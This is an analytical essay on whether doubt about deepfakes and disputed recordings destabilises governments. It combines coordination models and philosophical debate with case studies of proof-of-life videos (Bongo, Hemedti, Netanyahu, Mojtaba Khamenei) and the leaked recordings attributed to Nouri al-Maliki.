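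In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) explain how a little private uncertainty often removes this indeterminacy. Each player gets a slightly different signal of the regime's strength and joins if the regime looks weak enough. In Baker and colleagues' version, a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff for joining must believe that the coup will succeed with probability 1/(1 + b/k), where b is the gain from a successful coup and k is the loss from a failed one. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, this probability is two-thirds, the same as for the officer above.

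When the signals are very precise, the regime falls only if θ is no higher than b/(b + k), which here is one third. A person at the cutoff cannot tell whether most colleagues saw slightly weaker or slightly stronger signals, so every share of joiners from none to all seems equally likely. Success is therefore likely enough to justify joining, at least two-thirds, only if a third of them or fewer could topple the regime. A regime that would fall to a revolt by 40% of its officers survives, even though they all know almost exactly how weak it is and would gain by moving together.

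Differences between the officers' readings protect this regime. If the officers were all equally unsure, and knew it, their uncertainty would not stop them from acting together. But private readings do not protect every ruler. In the model, if just 20% of officers are enough to topple a regime, it is certain to fall, whereas with exact shared knowledge it might have survived because nobody wanted to rebel first.

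### Rulers who manipulate what people see

Rulers can also try to shape these readings. In the model in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013), citizens are unsure how well the regime could resist an uprising, and the regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is. The citizens are rational and know the regime may be doing this. According to Edmond's 2007 draft of the article, manipulation can still improve the regime's chances because it exploits differences between individual beliefs.

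The published model has two main results. With a fixed number of signals, the regime is harder to overthrow if each signal is precise enough. If the number of signals grows, so that citizens learn more in total and manipulation takes more effort, the regime becomes easier to overthrow, unless it has strong economies of scale in controlling information, such as being able to censor many outlets with little more effort than one.

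The first result applies to a president's office that releases a single polished video. Doubt about the video's authenticity makes it a less precise signal and so may deprive the ruler of useful propaganda. The second result suggests why opponents demand more signals, such as a live press conference or a visit from foreign journalists. A government can keep the number of signals low by refusing these demands and censoring the press, but the refusal may also be a signal.

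*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) gives the ruler even more freedom, by letting the defender of a regime commit to any policy on what information people receive. It starts from the premise that the defender will manipulate information to make coordination collapse. For a government in trouble, several conflicting versions of a recording may serve that purpose better than one convincing denial, because officers who each believe a different version have little basis for acting together.

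### What coup records can test

Baker and colleagues fitted their model to records of about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. They counted 839 country-years with coup attempts, 376 of which had a successful one. As a rough measure of participation, they used the dataset's labels, treating "conspiratorial" attempts as weak and "popular" ones as strong. None of the 198 weak attempts succeeded, while 71 of the 82 strong ones did.

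This fits the idea that numbers matter, but the labels may partly reflect the results, because a plot that collapses early has no chance to attract support and a coup that wins gains supporters quickly. Capozza disagrees more fundamentally, arguing that arms, command and closeness to the ruler decide coups and that extra numbers add nothing. If that is right, a few well-placed officers' opinions of a video matter far more than those of the rest of the army.

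The researchers also used the model to simulate more reliable information, which hardly affected whether governments fell. Successful coups rose only from 173 to 173.4 among the 398 in that part of the data. The main change was in strong attempts that failed, which fell from 3 to about 1.2 because better information kept a few people from joining revolts that would fail.

This result is weak evidence against the ambiguity explanation. In the model, a coup attempt occurs whenever the expected benefit is positive, and the quality of information cannot affect that. The simulation therefore cannot test whether a doubtful video can set off an attempt. In the raw data, information was slightly more reliable in years with coups than in years without them, as expected if uncertainty made coordination harder. But the difference is small, and richer or more open countries differ from others in many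 ways.

Real people also may not reason as these models require. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that found only limited support for global-game predictions, and others in which people seemed to think just a few steps ahead about what others would do. Officers who reason this way would not need perfect common knowledge, and might move once they had heard two or three colleagues call the video a fake.

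### What decides which effect wins

Doubt helps plotters most when it is public and people draw the same conclusion from it. If viewers across the country agree that the president looked unnatural, and everyone can see that they agree, the video works like an announcement that the president is unfit. If half the officers instead think the video is fake and the other half think it shows a recovering patient, they learn mainly that they disagree. Plotters can try to overcome this division with an announcement of their own. Doubters who hear a rebel broadcast call the video a fake learn that others doubt it too, even if the rebels offer no new evidence.

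The subject of the recording matters just as much. Doubt about a video meant to prove that a ruler is healthy hurts the ruler, while doubt about a leaked recording of the same ruler ordering a murder helps him or her by weakening the evidence. Disputes over authenticity can therefore push a country in different directions.

Much also depends on how many people have to act together and whether they can talk safely. Five colonels who trust one another can discuss a video over dinner and learn that they share the same doubts, but fifty officers under surveillance can't. Rulers can make such doubt less dangerous by rotating commanders or encouraging them to inform on each other. Finally, a fit ruler can often end the dispute by appearing in public, so suspicion becomes more reasonable the longer the ruler stays out of sight.

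### Crowds

Crowds also have to coordinate, but anger at what a recording shows may move people who would never calculate the odds of success. Disputes over authenticity affect crowds mainly through motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) expects people who like a politician to believe the politician's claim of forgery, and opponents to take it as another lie and "hate them all the more for it". In that case, a recording can remain in public dispute even though both sides are certain about it, and the denial gives opponents another grievance.

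Careful reasoners can disagree about a denial, just as they can about a forensic test. Suppose an official denies that a recording of an order to attack a village is real. People who think the official would deny it either way learn nothing from the denial, but people who think the official admits mistakes should treat it as some evidence that the recording is fake.

Rumour can then provide the coordination that the recording did not. A clip may show a killing, but a message that people are gathering at the market lets readers know where others will be and when. People retelling the story can easily drop any caveats about the clip, and some people in the crowd may act on a claim about a recording they have not seen. The forgery explanation depends on whether they believe that claim, while the ambiguity explanation depends on whether the lack of a trusted answer let the rumour spread.

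Doubt can also keep crowds at home. Rini describes an authoritarian tactic of flooding people with conflicting material until they stop trusting any source. They may then give up judging evidence and believe whatever fits their existing views. Such people are hard to persuade, which makes it harder to organize a protest around a genuine recording of abuse.

Rini's article also contains an example that neither explanation covers well. In January 2018, the technologist John Wiseman documented a Reddit post in which a user asked for a fabricated sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya. The user thought the video would ruin Kadyrov's reputation even though everyone would know it was fake. Nobody seems to have made the video, but if the user was right, a forgery can harm someone by humiliating them, even when nobody believes it or is unsure whether it is real.

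### Voters

A voter doesn't need to know what other voters think of a recording before acting on it, and voting for the losing side is rarely dangerous. A denial therefore affects voters more simply, by giving a politician's supporters an excuse to stay. For example, a supporter might abandon a politician only if at least 75% sure that a bribery recording was real. The recording alone makes the supporter 85% sure, but the politician calls it a deepfake and the figure falls to 70%. The supporter still thinks the recording is probably real, but still votes for the politician.

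A denial can thus succeed without convincing anyone, and a few percent of voters can decide a close election. But plausibility still matters. Rini gives the example of Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official whom a reporter accused of sexual harassment in 2018. When the reporter released a recording, Fukuda said it was impossible to judge whether the voice was his, since people hear their own voices only through their own bodies. The public was not convinced, and he soon resigned. Survey experiments have tested whether a claim of AI forgery works better.

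In the short term, a successful denial usually keeps a politician in office. Instability may follow if the other side concludes that elections and courts cannot remove a politician even with recorded evidence. This process is slower than a coup or riot, and harder to trace to any single recording.

### Would people stop trusting recordings altogether?

Philosophers have debated what happens to a society once any recording might be fake. Rini's argument begins with testimony, meaning what people learn from what others tell them. Recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. They correct false statements, as when a tape from June 1972 contradicted Richard Nixon's denials about Watergate. They also discourage lying, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a camera may have captured it. Rini considers this second effect more important and calls the arrangement an epistemic backstop.

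Recordings can serve as an independent check on testimony, according to Rini, because watching one is more like seeing an event than hearing a report of it. If deepfakes become common, viewers will have to trust whoever made the recording, so it will become one more piece of testimony and lose that role. Rini mainly fears that a series of public disputes, or "backstop crises", will teach people to distrust every recording, even if few forgeries fool anyone.

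An obvious objection is that people have lived with faked photographs for a century without such a collapse. Rini gives four replies:

- Video and audio grip people more than still pictures do, so losing faith in them would be more disturbing.
- Machine learning lets a forger respond quickly to a challenge. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and journalists found two videos from different angles. In future, people could dismiss the second angle as another fake.
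- Automated production can flood the public with forgeries.
- Trust in photographs may have survived only because people could check them against video.

The second reply matters most for fragile states, where another recording of the same event may be the best available way to settle a dispute.

In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Don Fallis argues that videos will carry less information once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, and could become "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". In the officer's calculation, a video that is 20 times as likely to appear when an event happened as when it did not should move an undecided viewer from 50% to 95% confidence that it happened. If easier forgery reduces that ratio to 3, the viewer should only reach 75%. Genuine videos become less useful as evidence when forgeries are common, even if nobody believes a forgery.

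In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that the more catastrophic predictions rest on a mistake about why people trust recordings. The paper draws on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital editing made photographs easy to alter without causing a catastrophe. News photographers still avoid manipulation because their profession treats it as misconduct and punishes it. Sandy Goldberg similarly points out that someone who reads a thermometer relies on the many people who designed, calibrated and maintained it.

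On this view, trust in recordings has always depended on social norms, so deepfakes don't change the kind of trust viewers need. They break those norms and make recordings somewhat less reliable, but a society can respond by enforcing the norms. Habgood-Coote also questions whether recordings were ever the foundation that Rini describes. People may instead check many sources against one another, in which case they could still rely on the others after losing one independent check. Habgood-Coote accepts that deepfakes are a problem but thinks writers have concentrated on technical remedies for a largely social one.

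Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also disputes Rini's and Fallis's conclusions and argues that deepfake technology is not especially good at producing believable political misinformation. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* is closer to Rini's view, warning that any loss of trust weakens the justification that all videos provide, including genuine ones.

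Habgood-Coote's account of how trust works is better than Rini's, but it is less reassuring outside countries with a strong press. If trust depends on a profession that punishes fakery, it will be weakest where the government censors honest journalists and nobody punishes dishonest ones. Rini claims only that everyone alive in wealthy countries has grown up with recordings as a check on testimony. On this theory, deepfakes may destroy less trust where people never had much reason to trust official footage. The two theories disagree about where deepfakes would do the most harm, but both allow for serious disputes in fragile states.

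### Predictions of the ambiguity and forgery explanations

The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect from cases and statistics.

| Evidence | If ambiguity causes the instability | If believed forgeries cause it |
|---|---|---|
| True status of the recording | Unrest also follows genuine recordings that people doubt | Unrest mainly follows forged recordings |
| People who act | Those who doubt the recording or cannot decide | Those who think it is real |
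| Order of events | Public doubt appears before the action | People believe the recording before they act, and doubt comes late or never |
| Stated reasons | The recording looks fake, or the authorities cannot prove it real | The words or acts in the recording |
| Early finding from a trusted examiner | Confirming a genuine recording calms people | Exposing the forgery calms people |
| Change over time | Incidents increase as the public learns about deepfakes, even if forgeries remain rare | Incidents increase as convincing forgeries become more common |

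The coordination models add a prediction that makes the ambiguity explanation easier to refute. Doubt should threaten a ruler when it concerns the ruler's fitness and the doubters know that others share it. It should have little effect, or even help the ruler, when officers interpret the recording differently and cannot compare their views. If coups followed privately doubted recordings as often as publicly doubted ones, these models would have the cause wrong. If coups were no more common after either kind of recording than in similar countries without a disputed recording, existing crises would be the better explanation.

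## Case reports: videos released to prove that a leader is alive and fit to rule

Governments and armed groups release proof-of-life videos to show that their leaders are alive or fit to govern. Under the coordination model, public doubt about such a video should be especially dangerous to a ruler. Four disputes since 2018 allow a rough test. They involve Ali Bongo in Gabon, Hemedti in Sudan, and two leaders on opposite sides of the 2026 Iran war, Benjamin Netanyahu and Mojtaba Khamenei. Gabon was the only case in which soldiers tried to overthrow the leader soon afterwards.

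Leaders release these videos because they have been out of sight, which is itself a sign that something may be wrong. After two months of silence, an officer might conclude that the president can no longer govern, regardless of how the video looks. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the recording from the effect of the absence.

### Gabon's New Year address

Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and spent the following months in hospital and convalescing abroad. According to *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the "Deepfake" Video*, an investigation by the American magazine Mother Jones, the government released only a few pictures and a silent video, and some people said he was dead. On 9 December the vice-president finally announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke but was in good shape.

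The government had a reason to hide a serious illness. If the authorities had found Bongo unfit, the constitution would have made the president of the Senate interim leader and required an election within 60 days. The Bongo family had ruled since 1967, and Bongo had not named a successor. In November 2018 the Constitutional Court amended the constitution and gave some of his powers to the prime minister and vice-president, according to *Tensions running high in Gabon*, an analysis by the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank. The court had therefore acknowledged, weeks before the disputed video, that the president could not carry out all his duties.

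Bongo's advisers promised that he would give the usual New Year address, and the government released a video of it on 31 December. The video showed him seated and cut between two camera angles. Critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the normal number, and thought his speech sounded different from earlier recordings. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in two elections, called the video a deepfake. Moubamba said that Bongo's face was immobile and that his eyes moved out of time with his jaw.

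Marc Ona Essangui, a prominent activist and critic of the government, told Mother Jones that the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the changes. But he also said the government was trying to hide an illness that might make Bongo unfit to serve. On this view, the video was real but still a reason to distrust the government.

Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, compared the address with other videos of Bongo and said "something doesn't look right", while Deeptrace Labs thought it was not a deepfake. Both said they could not be certain, and they gave these opinions in March 2019, two months after the coup attempt. Later forensic analysis did not show that the video was a deepfake, and MIT attributes Bongo's appearance to some mixture of makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Bongo's later public appearances are better evidence than any of these tests. He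 attended a government ceremony in the capital, Libreville, on 15 January 2019 and a parade that August, so he was alive and his staff could simply have filmed him.

### What the plotters objected to

At 4.30 a.m. on 7 January 2019, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang of Gabon's Republican Guard read a statement on state radio. He said the president's address had "reinforced doubts about the president's ability" to carry out his duties, according to a Reuters report in Oman Observer's *Gabon thwarts military coup during president’s absence* (2019). Internet Without Borders quotes another passage, in which he condemns those who kept putting on display "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties".

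The soldiers do not allege forgery in either passage. The second is hard to reconcile with such an allegation, because they complain that Bongo's circle was exhibiting a sick man, which was possible only if he was in the video. The word "reinforced" in the first passage implies that the doubts predated the address. Mother Jones writes that the soldiers cited the video's "oddness" as proof that something was amiss with the president. That is a fair summary, but readers of an article about deepfakes can easily take it to mean that the soldiers thought the video was fake.

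The video gave even an officer who accepted it as real plenty of reason for alarm. Reuters described slurred speech and a right arm that Bongo seemed unable to move. If a trusted examiner had certified the video within an hour, the plotters' complaint would still have stood, and the certification might have strengthened it. Judging by the plotters' own words, Gabon better supports the explanation that they reacted to what the video showed than the explanation that they reacted to doubt about whether it was real, although writers on deepfakes usually cite it for the latter.

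It is also unclear how widely the deepfake theory had spread before the coup. MIT places the claims before 7 January, but the two press articles it lists date from March 2019 and February 2020. Gabon Review raised the question at some point in January. People were certainly suspicious about Bongo's health before the coup, and they may also have suspected that the video was synthetic.

A weaker version of the ambiguity explanation may still hold. Soldiers who believed the video was real may still have counted on public suspicion to bring people onto the streets, and Aviv Ovadya was surely right about the national mood when he told Mother Jones that the video created uncertainty "whether or not it is real". But the plotters also raised other grievances with the public. Ondo promised to act against those responsible for killing young people on 31 August 2016, in the violence after Bongo won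 re-election by fewer than 6,000 votes. He also accused the army's high command of failing to defend the nation. The Egmont Institute cites a survey in which only one in ten Gabonese were satisfied with the way things were, although a large majority rejected military rule.

### Why the coup of 2019 failed and the coup of 2023 succeeded

Ondo, who was 26, tried to make the revolt look bigger than it was by saying that a high-ranking officer commanded the unit and that other units were monitoring the situation. He called on the public to occupy strategic places. About 300 people gathered outside the station, but no other unit joined. The plotters were junior officers who did not control the Republican Guard's weapons, and gendarmes stormed the building within hours, killing two plotters. The government cut off the internet for 28 hours.

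If doubt about the video had brought many officers close to rebellion, some of them would likely have acted when a broadcast called for one. Their inaction is only weak evidence against the ambiguity explanation, because the gendarmes ended the attempt before undecided officers had long to think, and a lieutenant without weapons gave them little reason to expect success.

Bongo stayed in office for more than four years. His first return to Libreville is unlikely to have reassured anyone, because the authorities closed the ceremony to the press and public and he flew back to Morocco that evening. After people saw him in person at the August parade, the argument was about his condition. A Radio France Internationale correspondent who reported on his physical state that day lost his accreditation.

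Gabon's successful coup began in the early hours of 30 August 2023, minutes after the electoral authority declared that Bongo had won a third term in the 26 August election. Officers appeared on television, annulled the result and dissolved the state institutions, saying that the election had not been credible and that the government had ruled irresponsibly. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who commanded the Republican Guard, took power. He mentioned Bongo's illness among the country's grievances that day, but no dispute over a recording played a part in the coup.

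The plotters of both coups had similar grievances, a disputed election and an ailing president. The main difference was who led them. In 2019 a few members of the Republican Guard rebelled without its weapons, while in 2023 its commander used those weapons to rebel. This fits Capozza's view that arms and closeness to the ruler decide coups. It also suggests that the 2018 video affected when the failed 2019 attempt happened more than whether the government survived.

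### The reported death of Hemedti

In Sudan, most of the people who doubted the videos were the leader's enemies. After war broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the RSF's commander, was dead. They dismissed every sign of life as fake, and Mohamed records that their explanations included AI, a double, a twin brother and a humanoid robot. Well-known politicians repeated the claim that he was dead, and people went on believing it after deepfake detection had indicated that the footage was not synthetic.

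Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed people about the episode. Of 378 respondents who had seen a later video of Hemedti, 52.6% thought it was real, and the other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the result does not establish that most viewers believed the video. The survey also groups viewers who firmly disbelieved the video with those who were unsure, and only the unsure viewers fit the ambiguity explanation well.

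In answer to another survey question, about a third of 557 respondents said the news of his death had made them happy, which helps to explain the disbelief. Mohamed suggests that some saw his death as a punishment he deserved, while others hoped it might end the war. People with such hopes had a reason to reject a video that disappointed them, however good it was.

Hemedti's reappearance in person was harder to dismiss. In late December 2023 he began a tour of African capitals, where presidents including Uganda's Yoweri Museveni and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa received him. In January 2024 Sudan's army-led government recalled its ambassador from Kenya in protest at his welcome there. By protesting, the government treated him as alive, which closed the question at the official level. Beam Reports published its survey findings in 2025, after the tour, but respondents may have been reporting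 what they thought when they first saw the video. The survey therefore cannot show how many people changed their minds.

Neither the rumour nor Hemedti's reappearance had much visible effect on the battlefield. RSF fighters captured Wad Madani, one of Sudan's largest cities, in December 2023, days before the tour began. Hemedti's officers presumably had better ways than social media of learning whether he was alive, and the doubt was widespread among people whose obedience he did not need. The doubt cannot have caused the war, which was already under way. It most clearly affected later arguments about evidence. When Mubarak Ardol denied the leaked recording in July 2023, he remarked that it was now easy to imitate even the voices of the dead, which Mohamed reads as an allusion to Hemedti.

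### Netanyahu's videos of March 2026

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks on Tehran and other cities. In its second week, a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. Tuquero (2026) traced the rumour for the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*. The rumour began on 9 March with a false report that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother. Two American envoys had cancelled a visit to Israel, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting. That day someone posted what appears to be an AI-made video of a man resembling him, lying injured on rubble.

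On 12 March Netanyahu held a press conference by video, his first since the war began. Social media users shared a still in which his hand seemed to have six fingers and concluded that the video was AI-generated. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, explains that the apparent extra finger was the bulge of the palm below the little finger. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that the hand did have six fingers and called this a classic AI error.

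Netanyahu replied on 15 March with a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he joked about the rumour and held up both hands. Viewers objected that the coffee did not move in the cup and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok called this video a deepfake too. The next day he posted a video in which he chatted with people outdoors, and viewers noticed a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger. X's Community Notes, corrections written by users, labelled that video fake. On 17 March he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said President Trump had asked him to check that Netanyahu was all right.

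These objections were easier to answer than those in Gabon because people outside the prime minister's office had evidence too. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video to a September 2025 video of the café's interior, and researchers at Northwestern University read the date on the screen as 2026. The Northwestern tests for AI gave mixed results, which would have left a newsroom unsure if it had nothing else to go on. But GetReal Security, a company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of manipulation, and neither did three teams of experts whom Chowdhury reached through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Those teams thought that the odd pixels around the cup came from the strong contrast between the colours of the cup and the jacket, and that a phone's portrait mode had blurred the background.

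Chowdhury concludes that three videos could not settle the debate. That is true of the people still arguing on X, but there is no measure of how many people, in Israel or elsewhere, seriously thought Netanyahu was dead. Tuquero reports that "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count would include posts that mocked or denied the claim. Neither article mentions an Israeli soldier, minister or party acting on the rumour. It is hard to see why any would have, since they could telephone his office and reporters could question him.

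The suspicion had some general basis. In 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the group, says in its *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive "shows that the risk cuts both ways". When a government uses synthetic video against an enemy, that enemy's supporters have a reason to suspect that the government's own videos are fake.

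### Mojtaba Khamenei's absence

Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader, offered much less evidence. He took office on 8 March 2026, eight days after an airstrike wounded him and killed his father, Ali Khamenei. In late August, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported for Reuters in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* that Iranians had still neither seen nor heard him. Three people close to his inner circle had told Hafezi and McDowall in April that the strike disfigured his face and injured one or both legs, but that he was mentally sharp and joined meetings by audio link.

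The authorities and state-aligned media have released several substitutes for an appearance:

- On 12 March a television presenter read out his first message while the screen showed a still photograph, as Iran International reported.
- Iranian media published a portrait that also appeared on his new X account. Deccan Herald's *Did Iran use AI on 'unseen' Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei's photo?* reproduces a post saying that it carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images.
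- State television showed him teaching religious students and said it was broadcasting the footage for the first time. It gave no date, and NDTV reported suspicions that the clip was old.
- On 6 April state media released an AI-generated video of him.
- On 8 August the Mehr news agency posted a clip of him talking to a group of men. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) notes that Mehr did not say when or where anyone had filmed it. It lasted under 15 seconds, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* adds that media outlets noticed a resemblance to an earlier video.
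- On 24 August Iranian media released more undated footage, this time from before he took office.

The watermark indicates only that someone edited the portrait with Google's AI, which could mean anything from sharpening an old photograph to inventing a face. It does not show whether Khamenei is alive. The main problem with most of the clips is that they lack a date an outsider could check, such as the one on the café's screen in Netanyahu's video. Without one, even a real recording from 2024 that passed every deepfake test would not prove that Khamenei was alive in 2026.

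Accounts from people who say they have met Khamenei are no more reliable. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 21 July that contact with him was "increasing day by day", but in early August that it was "very difficult". State media then reported that the two had met in late July. Middle East Forum's *Where Is Mojtaba?*, an opinion article hostile to the government, says that Pezeshkian, in leaked remarks, described being taken blindfolded to a meeting where he exchanged written notes with Khamenei but never saw him. If the leak is accurate, even the president had no better proof than the public.

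### Whether anyone challenged Khamenei

After the first reports of Mojtaba Khamenei's injuries, several senior clerics expressed doubt and called for the return of the interim council that had governed between his father's rule and his own. His absence from his father's funeral in July raised questions even among loyal supporters, according to a Middle East Forum article. A video then circulated in which Ayatollah Mohammad Bagher Kharrazi, whose sister is married to Mojtaba's brother Massoud, said that an official had kept Mojtaba away from their father's office for three years. According to the article, this hinted that Massoud would have been the better choice.

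Media close to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, accused Kharrazi of sowing disunity, and the authorities reportedly arrested him. He then released a second video saying that the first had been edited and made with AI. Nobody has published a test of the first clip, so he may have been telling the truth, or he may have falsely dismissed a real recording as fake (the "liar's dividend"), perhaps under pressure. Either way, the objection in the first video was to Khamenei's place in the succession, not to the authenticity of the proof-of-life clips.

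No larger revolt followed. PBS reported that government appointments announced on 11 and 12 August surrounded Khamenei with longtime personal allies. By the end of the month, Fortune (2026) described a leadership that had coalesced around hardline generals and clerics, and NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* reported that it had become entrenched and taken a harder line. On 2 December the Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom, an influential clerical body, named Khamenei as the most suitable source of emulation, meaning a senior cleric whose religious rulings believers follow. There was still no confirmed footage of him recorded after his appointment. In nine months the doubt had produced no visible attempt to replace him, though rivals may be plotting in private and arresting critics reduces open criticism.

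The absence may even have helped, as Salem suggested for CNN in April in *Iran's new supreme leader is nowhere to be seen*. Middle East Forum suggests that officials can settle disputes and justify appointments in the name of a leader who never appears in public to contradict them. The coordination model offers another explanation, that generals who each guess differently about his health have no shared signal to act, such as a bad television address. By keeping him off screen, his circle avoids the mistake that Bongo's may have made.

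That advantage might not last. More than 20 Iranians told Reuters they were concerned about his absence. In the Reuters report, which Aaj News published as *How the absence of Mojtaba Khamenei is becoming a liability for Iran*, the historian Ali Ansari calls the situation "not sustainable in the long run".

### The recording or the absence

The table applies the four case questions to each leader.

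| Leader | Status of the recordings | Who doubted, and when | Did those who acted cite the doubt? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongo | Almost certainly genuine | Opponents and activists; illness suspected before the video, forgery perhaps mainly after the coup | They cited the video as a sign of illness | Election killings of 2016, long rule by one family |
| Hemedti | Genuine, according to detection tests | Supporters of the army, from early in the war | No known action | War already under way |
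| Netanyahu | Genuine, with independent corroboration | Social media users, within days | No known action | War already under way |
| Khamenei | Old or undated clips, an apparently AI-edited portrait, an AI-generated video | Iranians, some clerics and foreign media, since March | Critics cited his injuries or the succession | War, dominance of the Guards |

There is no good evidence in any of the four cases that people acted because they could not tell whether a recording was real. The leader's absence explains more, though how strongly it suggests incapacity depends on the circumstances. For example, if an incapacitated president is certain to stay out of sight for two months, and a healthy one has a 5% chance of doing so in peacetime, a two-month absence should raise a citizen's estimate of the chance of incapacity from 10% to 69%, before the citizen sees any video. If a foreign air force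 is hunting the leader, so that even a healthy one has an 80% chance of hiding for that long, the same absence should raise the estimate only from 10% to 12%.

The figures are invented, but the contrast helps to explain why months of absence did more damage to Bongo than to Khamenei. Bongo had no innocent reason to hide. Khamenei was a likely target for Israel, and everyone already knew he was wounded, so Iranians learned little from his absence. His reason to hide has weakened since the ceasefire of 8 April, which may be why Reuters heard more complaints in the summer.

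A video can give people more to infer from than a leader's absence alone, as Bongo's did by showing his symptoms to the whole country. It is much less useful for ending suspicion when the leader's staff film it, choose when to release it and then keep the leader hidden. Hemedti and Netanyahu dispelled suspicion more effectively once foreign presidents or café owners could vouch for them. In August a deputy head of the Basij, a paramilitary force under the Guards, promised footage of Khamenei among the public in the streets. If it appears, bystanders' accounts will be stronger evidence than the footage itself.

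These four cases cannot show how often a disputed video raises the risk of a coup, because nobody has counted the sick or wounded leaders whose videos people accepted without dispute.

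## Case reports: leaked recordings that the accused called fabricated

A government that releases a proof-of-life video wants people to believe it, while a politician caught on a leaked recording usually wants people to think it is fake. If the coordination model is right, doubt should help that politician, and unrest is more likely to come from people who have already made up their minds. Two long disputes can be used to check this, one over recordings attributed to Iraq's former prime minister Nouri al-Maliki and one over tapes of a chief minister in the Indian state of Manipur. People died in fighting in both places, but the order of events gives little reason to think the recordings caused it.

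### The recordings attributed to Nouri al-Maliki

By July 2022, Iraq had gone nine months without forming a government. The movement of the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr had won 73 of the 329 seats in the October 2021 election, more than any other group. The Coordination Framework, an alliance of mostly pro-Iranian Shia parties with Nouri al-Maliki as one of its leaders, blocked Sadr's attempts to govern without it, and in June all 73 Sadrist members of parliament resigned. Sadr and Maliki had been enemies since 2008, when Maliki, then prime minister, sent the army against Sadr's militia. Mahmoud, in *Iraq's former leader Nouri Al Maliki appears before judge*, calls their feud one of the main reasons for the deadlock.

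On 13 July Ali Fadhil, an Iraqi journalist living in the United States, published the first extract from a recording of a private meeting. According to the Kurdish news network Rudaw, a voice attributed to Maliki calls Sadr a murderer and a coward, and alleges a British plot to put Sadr in charge of Iraq and then hand the country to the Sunnis. The speaker also calls the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), an umbrella group of armed militias, cowards, and promises weapons to the militia representatives in the room. New Lines Magazine's *Leaked Recordings Reveal Toxic Paranoia Within Baghdad Political Class* reports that he repeatedly says the next stage is war.

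Fadhil released the material in extracts of about three minutes each, six of them by 22 July. Maliki said someone had fabricated the recordings to incite chaos, and some of his supporters blamed Iran or the United Kingdom. But a denial issued after the first extract had to remain credible as each new one came out.

Maliki's claim that the recordings were fabricated seems to have convinced few people outside his camp. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq Prosecution to Probe 'Maliki WikiLeaks'* reports that Iraqis dismissed the claim because the voice and the ideas were so like Maliki's. An official of the Emtidad Movement, a rival party, told Rudaw that anyone who heard the recordings would recognize the voice. These are impressions from journalists and politicians, and no survey measured how many Iraqis agreed.

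The clearest evidence that people believed the recording is how they acted. Videos posted on 17 July showed PMF loyalists setting fire to an office of Maliki's Islamic Dawa Party in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad. One video's caption said they did it because Maliki had called the PMF a nation of cowards. The caption may misidentify the arsonists, but the motive it gives is an insult they believed was real. The fire would have been no less likely if a trusted examiner had confirmed the recording that morning.

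### Sadr's change of mind

Sadr first told his supporters to dismiss the recordings because "we have no regard for Maliki". That reason did not commit him to a view on whether the recordings were genuine. On 18 July, the day after the fire, he took a much harder line. In a statement quoted by Rudaw, he advised Maliki to retire from politics and said that a man with such "destructive thoughts" had no right to lead Iraq. He also asked Maliki's allies to denounce the remarks, and he disclaimed responsibility in advance for any violence by third parties against Maliki.

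Hayder Al-Khafaji reports in an article for the London School of Economics that Sadr also accused Maliki's party of trying to kill him and suggested that Maliki surrender to the courts.

By 18 July, more extracts were available and Sadr had seen that other Shia groups were angry too. Either could explain this change better than new certainty about the voice. No forensic finding prompted it. Iraq's Supreme Judicial Council announced an investigation only on 19 July, and the Iraqi fact-checking group Tech 4 Peace did not publish its analysis until 21 July.

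### How local experts judged the voice

Tech 4 Peace's *What Is The Truth of The Circulated Allegations About The Audio Recordings* (2022) rejected Maliki's claim of forgery. Shafaq News' *Experts say the audio recordings attributed to al-Maliki are not fabricated* gives the group's reasons. The group heard no cuts or abrupt transitions, and the speaker's tone and the echo of the room stayed the same across five extracts. The speaker's pronunciation of certain words, including Sadr's name and the words for Sunnis and Shia, closely resembled Maliki's in a television interview on 20 July. The group also heard other people talking and moving chairs. It searched for voice-cloning tools and found none that could imitate Arabic, least of all colloquial Arabic.

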